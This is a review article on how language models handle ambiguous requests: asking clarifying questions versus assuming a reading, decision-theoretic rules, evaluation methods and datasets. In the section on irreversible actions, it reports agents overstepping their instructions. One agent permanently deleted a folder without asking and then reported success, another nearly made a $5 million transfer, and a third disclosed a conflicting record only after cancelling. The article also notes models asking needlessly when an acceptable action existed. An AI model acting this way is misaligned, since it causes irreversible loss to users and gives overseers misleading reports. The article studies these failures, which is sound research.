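# Asking clarifying questions versus silently assuming an interpretation in language models

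## Ambiguous requests and the ways a model can respond

People rarely type everything they mean, so some requests to language models are ambiguous, meaning they have two or more plausible readings that call for different responses. The model can ask the user which reading they meant, which is a clarifying question, or it can pick one and answer as though no other existed, which is a silent assumption. Linguists and psychologists have studied how people clear up misunderstandings in conversation for decades, and artificial intelligence researchers took an interest around the start of this century, mostly for dialogue systems. Today's chat models usually answer without asking. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that they seldom ask even about questions that they label ambiguous when told to check.

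### Five replies to one question

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example question "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film, and Scarlett Johansson did in the 2016 film. The user presumably intends one of these films, but the model can infer which only from the words of the question.

A model that replies "Scarlett Johansson" and stops has silently assumed which film the user means. The reply is right for one film and wrong for the other, and a parent who has just watched the 1967 cartoon can't tell from it that the answer is for the other film. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, calls this a "silent failure". In its example, a programmer asks an agent to "clean up" some data, and the agent takes that to mean dropna, a command that deletes entries with missing values. The programmer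 may have wanted it to fix misspelt names instead.

A few more words turn the same reply into a stated assumption: "In the 2016 film, Scarlett Johansson." The user can now see the choice and correct it. The October version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which describes how OpenAI's models should behave, recommends this approach for a question about popular colleges in Rochester. The model should list colleges in Rochester, New York, and invite the user to say if they meant a different Rochester. *ClarEval*, however, lists "I will assume the data is sorted" among the failures, on the grounds that the agent has invented a requirement instead of asking about it. The setting probably explains some of the disagreement, since a user can spot the wrong Rochester at a glance but can easily miss an assumption that shapes two hundred lines of code.

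The model could also answer both readings, with Holloway in 1967 and Johansson in 2016. Few responses would suit this question better. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) has the model write up to five readings, each paired with an answer. Five is enough for most of the ambiguous cases in existing datasets, and beyond that a clarifying question may work better than a list. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) is less favorable to lists because the number of valid answers can be vast.

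The model can also ask a clarifying question, such as "Do you mean the 1967 film or the 2016 one?" For the question "Who's on the roster of the giants?", which could refer to baseball teams in San Francisco and Japan or a football team in New York, OpenAI accepts either a clarifying question or a comprehensive answer. It treats a bare guess as a violation unless the model has relevant context, such as a stored note that the user supports the San Francisco team.

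The remaining option is to abstain, or decline to give a definite answer, with or without asking a question. "I can't tell which film you mean" and "I don't know" are both abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly as any response that refrains from answering directly, including one that adds caveats or answers only part of the question, so a clarifying question also counts.

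These categories overlap, and researchers define them differently. Su and Cardie label answering and asking separately, so a reply that does both gets both labels. *It Depends* (2025) sorts replies into hedging ("if you meant X..."), answer attempts and clarifications, and defines a clarification as a request for information that offers no interpretations. This definition leaves it unclear how to label a question that names the two Jungle Book films. Ask rates (the share of requests to which a model responds with a clarifying question) are therefore hard to compare across papers without checking the labelling rules.

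### Ambiguity, missing facts, false premises and ignorance

A request can have a clear meaning and still be underspecified, meaning that it lacks a fact the model needs to answer it well. Kirichenko and colleagues give the example of a dog owner who has a prescription for prednisone at 5 milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog. The owner leaves out the dog's weight, which determines the dose. A 10-kilogram dog would need 50 milligrams, and a 30-kilogram dog would need 150.

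A user who asks which Oscar Scarlett Johansson won for voicing a snake is relying on a false premise, since she won none for that role. The helpful reply corrects the mistake, because asking what the user meant would not address it. OpenAI updated its Model Spec in August 2026 partly to clarify how assistants should handle such premises, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

A model may also lack the knowledge to answer a clear question, such as who voiced the snake in the Finnish dub of the 1967 film. The question has only one reading and omits no details, and a clarifying question would be useless because the user doesn't know the answer either.

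The literature does not distinguish consistently between ambiguity and underspecification. OpenAI classifies "Help me write a Valentines day card to my husband" as an ambiguous message, though it is clear what the user is asking for, and the model only lacks details about the husband and the tone the user wants. Su and Cardie use "underspecified" for questions with several readings. A rough way to tell the two apart is to try listing the alternatives. The snake question has two, and a model could answer both. The dog's possible weights are too many to list, but a model could give one formula that covers them all.

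A model can also miss an ambiguity because it doesn't know all the correct answers. Tang and colleagues write W(x) for the set of all correct answers to a question x, and M(x) for the subset that a particular model can produce with more than negligible probability. The question has "world ambiguity" when W(x) contains more than one answer. The model's own ambiguity is the size of M(x). If a model has learned about the 2016 film but not the 1967 one, W(x) contains two answers and M(x) contains one. Encouraging that model to ask more often would probably do little for this question, because it doesn't know of a second reading to ask about.

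To estimate M(x), Tang and colleagues prompt the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each candidate, the model rewrites the question so that only that answer would be right, for instance by adding "in the 1967 animated film", and then answers the rewritten question several times from scratch. Candidates that the model reliably gives again stay in the set. Tang and colleagues call the rewritten question a "clarification", although it states a reading and asks the user nothing. It must have exactly one answer, and that answer must be valid for the original question. Two rewrites with the same answer count as one, so two readings that lead to the same answer do not make a question ambiguous.

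### Six types of ambiguity

Su and Cardie sort ambiguous questions by what the wording leaves open.

| Type | What the question leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The year, date or season | "Who was the president?" |
| Identity | Which of several people or things with one name | "Who is Ben Stone?" |
| Version | Which form of a single work or product | "Who played Annie?" (versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014) |
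| Scope | How broad or narrow an answer to give | "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" (a continent, a front, one battle) |
| Meaning | The sense of the words | "What is the flower of the dead in Spanish?" (a translation or a cultural symbol) |
| Place | The country or region | "When does MasterChef Junior start in 2018?" (US or UK dates) |

Identity and version ambiguity are easy to confuse. Ben Stone is an identity case because several unrelated characters share the name. Annie and the Jungle Book question are version cases because each involves one story that filmmakers have retold. A question can also belong to more than one type. "Who was the president?" is the usual example of time ambiguity, but it doesn't name a country either. A leftover category covers the rest, such as half-finished phrases and references to something nobody has mentioned.

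The scheme suits its material, short factual questions like those people type into a search engine, but other settings need other types. *Who's That Player?* (2026) covers spoken questions to a system for watching sport. The question "How did the player's performance compare to Son?" doesn't specify whether to compare goals, assists or passing accuracy. The phrase "the one in the black uniform" could refer to any of several people on the field.

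### Common ground, and why speakers leave things out

People send requests like these because they work well enough on other people. The standard explanation for why they work comes from psychology and centers on common ground, which means the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and believe they share.

Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, argue that uttering a sentence does not by itself add anything to common ground. Suppose Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob may hear "sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think Connie is leaving her husband. A contribution therefore has two phases. The speaker presents an utterance, and the listener accepts it by giving some evidence of having understood. They stop when both believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes",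 which Clark and Schaefer call the grounding criterion. This criterion is lower for ordering a coffee than for agreeing on a dose of medicine.

Often the evidence is the listener's next reply. In one recorded conversation a man asks how much Norman gets off, and the other person answers "only Friday and Monday", which shows the man that his question was understood to be about time off. An answer of about six hundred pounds a month would have exposed the misunderstanding at once. The snake question lacks this check, because "Scarlett Johansson" is a sensible answer on its face, and a user who doesn't know who voiced the snake can't always tell from the name which film the model picked.

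Listeners also ask for clarification, which takes little effort. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe Alan asking Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. Speakers count on such exchanges as an ordinary part of asking a question. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, found that people try to minimise their joint effort, and a speaker who works to perfect a sentence may create more work for the pair than one who offers a rough version and lets the listener query it. Clark and Brennan give three reasons why speakers offer rough versions: they are short of time, they make errors, and they sometimes don't know enough about the listener to judge what will be sufficient. One speaker trying to identify an abstract figure said "the person ice skating that has two arms?"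 with a questioning tone, because only the partner could tell whether that was enough.

Speakers may also not notice that they have left something out. In the sports study, people who asked for a player's statistics without saying whether they meant the match or the season got answers that felt wrong, even though the system had assumed a plausible time frame. *Who's That Player?* takes this as a sign that people often did not realize their question was incomplete.

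A terse request is therefore reasonable as long as the listener asks about anything important that is unclear. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) gives the model that responsibility at the start of an exchange, because the user knows things about the task that the model does not. Human conversation is an imperfect guide to how often a model should ask, though. Clark and Brennan stress that the effort of grounding depends on the medium, and a typed question that the user must read and answer takes longer than a spoken "have a car?"

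### Clarifying questions and follow-up questions

A model can ask a question to clarify or to follow up. Shaikh and colleagues describe clarifying questions as checking what the other person has said, and follow-up questions as taking that understanding for granted and building on it. A teacher is clarifying when a student describes being the leader of the class, a bit like a president or mayor, and the teacher says "Oh, like a head girl?" An example of a follow-up is a supporter asking "Are you happy about the new position?" when someone's friends are upset about their move to a new job.

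*A recipe for annotating grounded clarifications* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) adapts a test from Gabsdil for deciding whether a question is a clarification. If the question sounds odd with "O.K." in front of it, it is a clarification. For example, Lara says that there are only two people in the class, and Matthew asks "Two people?" His question is a clarification because he could hardly say "O.K., two people?" But when a sergeant reports an accident and the lieutenant asks "Who is hurt?", the question is not a clarification, because the lieutenant could naturally say "O.K. Who is hurt?"

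Benotti and Blackburn point out that the simple test can give the wrong result. Someone following directions can say "O.K. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" and still be checking the instruction, because "O.K." can mean anything from "I heard you" to "I did it". They replace "O.K." with evidence that the listener has done what the speaker wanted. For example, "O.K., I did it. So you want me to go above the carpenter?" no longer works as a check on the instruction.

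The stricter test is the better one for requests to a model. The simple test would wrongly class "How much does she weigh?" as a follow-up, because "O.K. How much does she weigh?" is a natural thing to say to the dog owner. The stricter test correctly classes it as a clarifying question, because the model needs the weight before it can answer, so "I've worked out the dose. How much does she weigh?" is absurd. "Would you like to know about the rest of the cast?", added to a finished answer about the snake, passes both tests and is a follow-up.

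Grammar does not help identify clarification requests, since people phrase most of them as statements. Researchers also disagree on how specific a clarifying question has to be. *ClarEval* counts "Can you provide more details?" as a failure because it does not specify which details are missing, but Su and Cardie give the same sentence to their labelling model as an example of a clarifying question.

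### How developers train models to reply

Whether a model asks a clarifying question depends a good deal on its training. A base model only predicts the next piece of text. Developers usually train it further in three stages, which Kirichenko and colleagues describe.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, so teaching it to ask clarifying questions requires examples of them. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* tries two sources: clarification requests picked at random from a fixed list, and ones that a model writes to fit the particular ambiguity. In preference training, the next stage, people or another model compare replies to the same request, and training moves the model towards the ones they preferred.

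The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, often against a stored correct answer, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. RLVR suits mathematics and code, where a program can determine whether an answer is correct.

Preference training and RLVR both need a score or a comparison, and its timing matters a lot. A single-turn reward scores one reply without considering what follows, while a multi-turn reward depends on how the conversation turns out. If a user asks when the first Harry Potter came out and the model replies "In which country?", a single-turn reward based on an answer key gives no credit because the reply contains no date. With a multi-turn reward, the user can name the country, the model can give a date, and the score for that date counts towards the clarifying question.

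Another language model usually plays the user during such training. In *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025), the source of the Harry Potter exchange, this simulated user has an unambiguous version of the question. It may answer only from that version and must not reveal it. If the hidden version asks about the first film rather than the first book and mentions no country, the simulated user answers "In which country?" with "I don't know", and the model has used a turn without clarifying the question.

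## When a clarifying question is worth asking

A clarifying question takes some of the user's time but may lead to a better answer. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, puts both on the same scale. Suppose a user asks a model who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book, and the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the 2016 film and 0.3 to the 1967 film. Asking which film the user means makes sense if a 0.3 chance of a wrong answer would be worse for the user than the interruption.

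### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that the model's favoured reading is correct. A right answer has value 1 and a wrong one has value −L, where L is the harm a wrong answer does beyond being useless. Asking a question subtracts c from this value and reveals the correct reading with probability q. If it doesn't, perhaps because the user replies "I don't know", the model goes with its favoured reading.

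Answering at once is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. Asking is worth 1 with probability q and p − (1 − p)L with probability 1 − q, less the cost c. The difference between asking and answering is

q(1 − p)(1 + L) − c

so asking pays when c is less than q(1 − p)(1 + L). Here 1 − p is the chance that the guess would have been wrong, 1 + L is the gap between a wrong answer and a right one, and q is the chance that the question closes the gap.

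For the snake question, suppose p = 0.7 and the user always replies clearly, so q = 1. If a wrong answer is useless but harmless (L = 0), asking is worthwhile as long as the inconvenience to the user is at most 0.3, or 30% of the value of a right answer. If the user is about to print the name in a theatre programme and L = 2, the limit rises to 0.9. Both limits halve if the user ignores half of all questions.

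Under this rule, the model should answer without asking when its confidence p is at least 1 − c/(q(1 + L)). *Act or Escalate?* (2026) derives the same threshold, with q = 1, for an agent that can pass a decision to a human. If taking up the human's time is a tenth as bad as making a mistake, the agent should act alone once it is 90% sure.

Voice assistants have a harder time reaching such thresholds because, as *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) points out, they can be wrong about whether someone was speaking to them, who it was, and what the person said. An assistant that is 95% sure of each is about 86% sure of all three. If the penalty for asking is 0.3, it should act without asking only when L is below about 1.1. It could probably play a song without asking, but it should ask before unlocking a door.

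### When every reading has the same answer

Now suppose the user asks which studio made the Jungle Book film. The model still can't tell which of the two films they mean, but Disney made both, so asking has no value, however large L is. The rule depends on the probability that the answer is right, which can be much higher than the probability of any one reading.

Designers of medical software used this principle long before language models. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) discusses programs such as Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. The paper defines the value of a test as the most the decision maker would pay to see its result. That value is zero if the doctor would choose the same treatment whatever the result.

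*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to requests about meetings, apartments and the allocation of objects. An agent should act if one action is acceptable under every preference the user might have. If someone wants to meet after lunch and lunch might end at one or at two, three o'clock works either way. The agent should ask when each possible preference is achievable but no single action suits them all, and it should propose relaxing a constraint when the request is impossible as it stands. The models tested could recognise cases that called for a question or a relaxed constraint, but they also asked or proposed relaxing a constraint when an acceptable action was available.

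### The general formula

Real requests can have many readings and many possible replies. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the general version of the rule. Let b(θ) be the probability that the model gives to each possible intent θ, and let U(θ, a) be the value of response a when the intent is θ. The best that the model can do without asking is

V(b) = max over a of Σ b(θ) U(θ, a)

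A question has several possible replies y, and each would change the model's probabilities from b to some new set b_y. The value of information (VoI) is the expected gain from hearing the reply before responding:

VoI = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

The model finds the question with the highest value of information (VoI) and asks it if that value exceeds c, the penalty for asking. It recalculates after each reply and responds once no question's VoI exceeds c. Suppose a request has two readings, the likelier with probability p, and the user replies clearly with probability q and otherwise not at all. If a correct response is worth 1 and a wrong one −L, the VoI is q(1 − p)(1 + L).

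If asking carries no penalty, VoI is never negative, because the model can always ignore the reply and respond as it would have without it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) restates the proof, which assumes that the model updates its probabilities correctly and picks the best response from the same options before and after the reply.

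The theory of the value of information dates from the 1960s, in work by Howard Raiffa, Robert Schlaifer and Ronald Howard. *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) applied it to clarifying questions. In the paper's example, Terry asks an online forum for help with environment variables on Ubuntu, an operating system. "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" is a good question. Asking about the make of Terry's wifi card is less useful, because the answer is unlikely to matter. Asking whether Terry runs one exact version and kernel is too specific, because a "no" would reveal very little.

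To score a question about a forum post, Rao and Daumé multiply the probability of each possible answer by how complete the post would be with that answer added, then sum the results. They collected about 77,000 posts from three technical forums, each post with a question from a reader and the poster's reply. For each new post, their system takes candidate questions from the ten most similar posts and ranks them, using neural networks to estimate the probabilities and completeness.

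Ten experts then judged 500 posts, with two experts per post. At least one expert had picked the system's top question as best in 27.7% of cases, against 17.5% for a random ranking and 25.2% for a similar network trained without the formula. The two experts seldom agreed on the best question. When Rao and Daumé removed the question that a reader had actually asked, the system's advantage over the other neural networks was no longer statistically significant. Their score also leaves out V(b) and c, which doesn't affect the ranking but means the score can't be used to decide whether to ask at all.

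Dong and colleagues tested the complete rule with language models, which estimate the probabilities and simulate the replies themselves. In one comparison, each question carried a penalty of 0.05, a correct guess at an animal was worth 1, and a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10. The system using the rule correctly guessed alpaca after eight questions, while a system that kept asking until it was 90% confident needed seventeen to make the same guess. In the medical case, the 90% system stopped after nine questions with the wrong diagnosis, irritable bowel syndrome. The system using the rule asked thirteen and changed the diagnosis to constipation.

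### Estimating the probabilities by sampling intents

To decide whether to ask, a model needs an estimate of how likely each reading is. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2025) estimates this with a method called Intent-Sim. The model writes a clarifying question and then answers it ten times in the user's role, with some randomness. A second model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If someone asks how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston has, 80% of the answers might refer to awards she won and 20% to nominations. The method then computes the entropy of these shares, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread more evenly across readings. Higher entropy makes a stronger case for asking.

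Entropy doesn't depend on L or c, so Zhang and Choi give each method a budget: it may ask about 10, 20 or 30% of requests and has to pick those where clarification will improve the answer. A method that picks at random gets about 30% of the possible improvement from a 30% budget. On factual questions, GPT-3 with Intent-Sim got 49%, but so did a simpler method that samples answers to the original question and measures their spread. On translation, Intent-Sim got 24%, which is worse than random. It did best overall in four of the six combinations of model and task, but the margins were small. Its highest score for distinguishing requests where clarification would improve the answer from those where it wouldn't was 0.628, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models are old, and newer ones may simulate users better.

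In Zhang and Choi's experiments, clarification raised GPT-3's accuracy on ambiguous factual questions from 51.8% to 61.8% when the intended readings were chosen to reflect what people probably meant, and from 22.7% to 40.8% when every reading counted equally. Accuracy without clarification was higher in the first case mostly because some questions have one reading that people usually intend. Someone who says "She's from Boston" rarely means Boston, Georgia, so a model that assumes Massachusetts is usually right.

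In the more realistic test, GPT-3 got nearly four in ten answers wrong even after clarification. The basic rule assumes that a model with the right interpretation will answer correctly. When it doesn't, the question wastes the user's time, so q should be the probability that the model ends up with the right answer, rather than just a clear reply. Sampling answers to the original question can't distinguish ambiguity from a lack of knowledge, because either can make the answers vary. Intent-Sim avoids this problem by sampling the user's possible intents instead.

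### Simulating the question before asking it

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues estimate every term in the formula at once, with a method called REVOIR. Given an ambiguous question, a language model writes five guesses at what the user means and scores how well each fits the conversation. It drafts five clarifying questions and predicts how a user with each intent would reply to each question. For each reply, it drafts a final answer and grades it against that user's intent. These grades are used to estimate how good the final answer will be if the model asks first. REVOIR compares this with the estimate for answering now, after subtracting a penalty for messages that exceed the user's word limit.

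They tested it on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, with another language model simulating the user. These are the results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, when the conversation ends with the first answer.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tight word limit | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, loose word limit | 5.6 | 0.553 |
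| Same method, but maximising information | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Prompt to reason, then ask or answer | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| The same prompt, best of 20 attempts | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| Model shown the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

With two questions, REVOIR closes about a third of the gap between a direct answer and the ceiling, and with five or six it closes a little under half. The ordinary prompt does nearly as well as REVOIR with about three questions, so REVOIR saves questions more than it improves answers. Taking the best of 20 attempts scores highest but uses more than three times as much text as any REVOIR setting.

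The version that maximises information gain asks the most questions but benefits little from them. It rewards any question that narrows down the user's intent, even if the answer to the user's request would stay the same. Asking which Jungle Book film the user means would score highly even if the user only wants to know the studio and the films share one. Information gain is equivalent to value of information only if the goal is to identify the intent for its own sake.

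The advantage was larger on ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 50 to 52% of the preferences, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked an eleventh as many questions. It satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences to learn from. A model trained specifically to ask questions on this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

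In another version of the CondAmbigQA test, the user could correct a wrong answer. Answering directly can then reveal what the user meant, as a question would, because the user's correction shows it. Suppose a correction always leads to the right answer, and let k be the trouble it causes the user. Answering first is worth 1 − (1 − p)k and asking first is worth 1 − c, so asking first is better only if c is less than (1 − p)k. At p = 0.7, a correction has to be more than three times as much trouble as a question for asking first to be better. At the loosest word limit, REVOIR went from 5.6 questions to 2.6 questions and 1.3 corrections, with slightly better answers. The other methods asked more questions than before. All this depends on the user noticing the mistake, though.

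Users don't always cooperate, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had the simulated user decline to answer a fifth of the questions, with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." When the conversation ended at the first answer, REVOIR was still the most accurate, even without advance information about this behavior.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, when allowed to reason, did better by answering directly than with any method that asked questions, which suggests that asking was sometimes unnecessary. When asked who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street, it listed actors from four versions. If a list is a good response to every reading, V(b) is already close to its maximum and a question can add almost nothing. But the scoring did not penalise length, and a user who wanted one name would have to read through four to find it.

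### Measuring regret

A model can get the right answer and still handle the conversation badly, so *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores the conversation as a whole. Its benchmark, RegretBench, lists the possible intents behind each ambiguous request and the features that separate them, such as whether a contestant is male or female. It picks one intent at random, and a simulated user answers the model's questions based on that intent. The score is 1 if the model identifies the intent and 0 otherwise, minus penalties for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes and for questions that don't help.

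Regret is the reward of a reference planner, a program that plans its questions using the list of features, minus this reward. Ta and colleagues divide regret by the planner's advantage over the best immediate guess. A normalised regret of 0 matches the planner, 1 matches the best immediate guess, and anything above 1 is worse than that guess. The table shows some results on factual questions, with at most five rounds of questions.

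| Model | Correct intent | Average turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 71% | 1.1 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout identified the intent as often as GPT-4.1 but took nearly twice as many turns, which cancelled almost all the benefit of asking. K2-Think V2 was more accurate than Qwen but would have earned far more reward by guessing. It lost reward mostly because it produced so much text.

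The planner is a demanding standard. Its reward, which equals a model's reward plus that model's regret, is about 0.996 out of a possible 1 for most of the models. The planner loses almost no reward by asking questions, so nearly all the reward a model loses for its wording counts as regret. Ta and colleagues describe regret as relative to the benchmark and don't claim that the planner is the best possible in free conversation.

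RegretBench is also a better test of whether a model asks well than of whether it should ask at all. Ta and colleagues removed requests with one dominant reading and made the remaining intents equally likely, so p is low from the start. A wrong answer scores 0, which corresponds to L = 0. Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be preferable when more is at stake.

Vague or contradictory users made conversations longer. Llama 4 Maverick identified the intent about 77% of the time with every type of user, but it took 1.6 turns with cooperative users and 2.5 with contradictory ones. Shopping requests were harder than factual questions. Llama 4 Maverick was the best of three models at finding the product the user wanted, but its normalised regret was 0.99, so its questions barely justified the extra turns.

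### Actions that cannot be undone

The case for asking is strongest when an agent is about to do something permanent. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that a chatbot's mistake is usually bad information, while an agent's mistake can be a deleted record or a sent message. The agent may also build several more steps on a wrong assumption before anyone notices, and L has to include the harm from those steps too. If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.1 and always works, the confidence needed to act without asking is 90% when L is 0, 99% when L is 9, and 99.9% when L is 99.

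When the stakes are high, the basic rule must also account for the agent's option to do nothing. With p = 0.7 and L = 20, acting on a guess is worth −5.3, so under the basic rule a question would be worth up to 6.3. But if doing nothing is worth 0, a question can only raise the outcome from 0 to 1, so it is worth at most 1. Heckerman and colleagues give the threshold for choosing between acting and not acting, which in these terms is L/(1 + L), or about 95% here. An agent that is less sure than that and can't get an answer from the user should leave the files alone.

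Agents don't reliably ask before taking irreversible actions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an instruction that escalated from archiving a copy of one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking and reported success. In another case, only a lack of funds stopped a $5 million transfer. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines requests that match more than one record. In one test with an irreversible cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other match in 63% of the runs where it acted, but it did so in its final message, too late for the user to stop the cancellation.

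Developers can also make L smaller. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates actions that change nothing, actions that the agent can reverse exactly, actions that it can only make up for with some loss, and actions with no remedy. A better model can't remove the loss from the last two kinds once it has acted, but better tools can prevent it, for instance by making deletions reversible or leaving permanent steps until last. A trash folder with a restore button removes much of the need to ask before deleting a file.

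### Readings the model never considered

The model with information about only the 2016 film sets p to 1, so by the rule it should never ask. REVOIR would make the same mistake if none of its five guesses matched what the user meant.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, show that an incomplete list of possibilities can hurt a model's performance. They trained models to play Twenty Questions, scoring each question by how much it would narrow down a fixed list. One model's list had 100 assorted animals and the other's had 100 mammals, but both had to guess animals of any kind. With only mammals on the list, "Is it a mammal?" scores about zero, since the answer is always yes. The model trained with the mammal list did worse than an untrained one on animals that weren't mammals. It also did worse than the other trained model on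 mammals, possibly because models learn more useful distinctions from a more varied list.

A model could set aside some probability for readings that aren't on its list, but the formula doesn't specify how much. An open question such as "Which version do you mean?" offers some protection, because the user can name a film the model hadn't thought of. REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues both score a question by the replies they can simulate, so their scores leave out this benefit.

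### Wrong probabilities

Even with a complete list, the probabilities may be wrong. If p = 0.7, L = 2 and c = 0.5, asking is worth 0.9 before subtracting c, for a net gain of 0.4. A model that estimates p as 0.8 calculates the question's value as 0.6 and still asks, so the error does no harm. But if it estimates p as 0.9, the calculated value falls to 0.3, so it answers without asking and misses the 0.4 gain. *Act or Escalate?* proves that when an agent's estimates are consistently too high or too low, its expected loss rises with the size of the bias.

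Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less so for diagnosing patients. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, their method scored 5.01 across the two tasks, against 3.65 for the best alternative, even though they had tuned the alternatives for that penalty. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a tuned confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities the method should never do worse on average than asking nothing, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. That matters less when the penalty is small, because most questions are then worth asking anyway.

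### Several questions in a row

Most of these methods calculate only what the model would gain by asking one question and then responding, so they can undervalue a useful series of questions. Suppose a user asks when MasterChef Junior started, and could mean the US or the UK version and either the first series or the latest. If the four readings are equally likely and have different dates, a guess has a 25% chance of being right. Knowing either the country or the series raises that to 50%, a gain of 0.25. With L = 0 and a penalty of 0.3 per question, neither question is worth asking alone. Asking both raises the chance to 100%, a gain of 0.75 for a total penalty of 0.6.

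Heckerman and colleagues describe the same problem with medical tests. Checking every sequence takes too long, so they suggest a shortcut for when no single test is worth its cost. The program ranks the tests from best to worst and works out the value of doing the top two together, then the top three, and so on. If any of these groups is worth its cost, the program starts with the top test and then recalculates.

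Choosing the best next step each time works well for many problems, and it achieves at least 63% of the best possible result if each new observation adds less than the one before. Krause and Guestrin (2014) prove in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* that value of information doesn't have this property. It can take several observations to justify changing a decision, so the first few may seem worthless.

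In practice the loss may be small. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study in which looking only one test ahead did little harm to a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) argues that the loss is also small when a user's preferences are related, since one reply then helps to predict the others, but that it will probably grow when the model can ask only a few questions. Kriz and colleagues compared models trained to look one and two steps ahead. Looking two steps ahead helped a great deal in a task built so that the first question was useful only for what it made possible later, but much less in Twenty Questions. A model can also avoid the problem by asking both questions in one message, such as "Which country, and which series?", as long as the user answers both.

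## Datasets of ambiguous requests

To test whether a model asks clarifying questions at the right times, researchers need requests with known interpretations and an answer for each. They usually get them by searching for the interpretations of real questions, writing the clarifying conversations themselves, or deleting a fact from a complete problem. The choice of method affects what a test can measure and what kinds of mistakes its labels contain.

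### Finding the readings of real questions

The Natural Questions dataset paired questions that people had typed into Google with answers from Wikipedia, on the assumption that each question had one answer. Its annotators agreed only about half the time, which Min, Michael and colleagues (2020), in *AmbigQA*, attributed largely to ambiguity. They had crowdworkers search Wikipedia for every plausible answer to 14,042 of the questions and, for each answer, edit the question as lightly as possible so that only that answer would be right.

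One question, about when the film of Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone came out, has an ambiguity that is easy to miss. The film premiered at the Odeon Leicester Square in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November. One rewritten version of the question adds "at the Odeon Leicester Square" and the other adds "in cinemas".

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, report that about 56% of the questions are ambiguous, but that figure is for the test set only. The share is 51% in the development set, 47% in the training set and about 49% overall. Min and colleagues think the training figure is lower because only one worker looked at each training question, whereas two workers and a checker handled the others. The test set also contains more hard questions.

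AmbigQA has rewritten questions but no clarifying questions. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) adds clarifying questions for 5,653 ambiguous questions. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted them, and people revised the drafts where needed. CondAmbigQA, the dataset used to test REVOIR, instead pairs each answer with the condition under which it is right. For the question about who played Santa in Miracle on 34th Street, the condition would be the version of the film.

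### Writing the conversation

Many searches are too vague for anyone to list the answers. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues, 2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset built from 198 short searches, such as "dinosaur". The searches came from an annual test of search engines, whose organisers had already listed 762 things users might want from these searches.

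Crowdworkers pretended to be a voice assistant, skimmed three pages of search results and wrote six clarifying questions for each search. Two experts removed bad questions and added ones to fill gaps. Other workers then answered the questions as a user with a particular aim would, which produced 10,277 question-answer pairs. Of the 198 searches, only 57 have several distinct meanings. The other 141 have one meaning with several aspects, so they are closer to underspecified than ambiguous.

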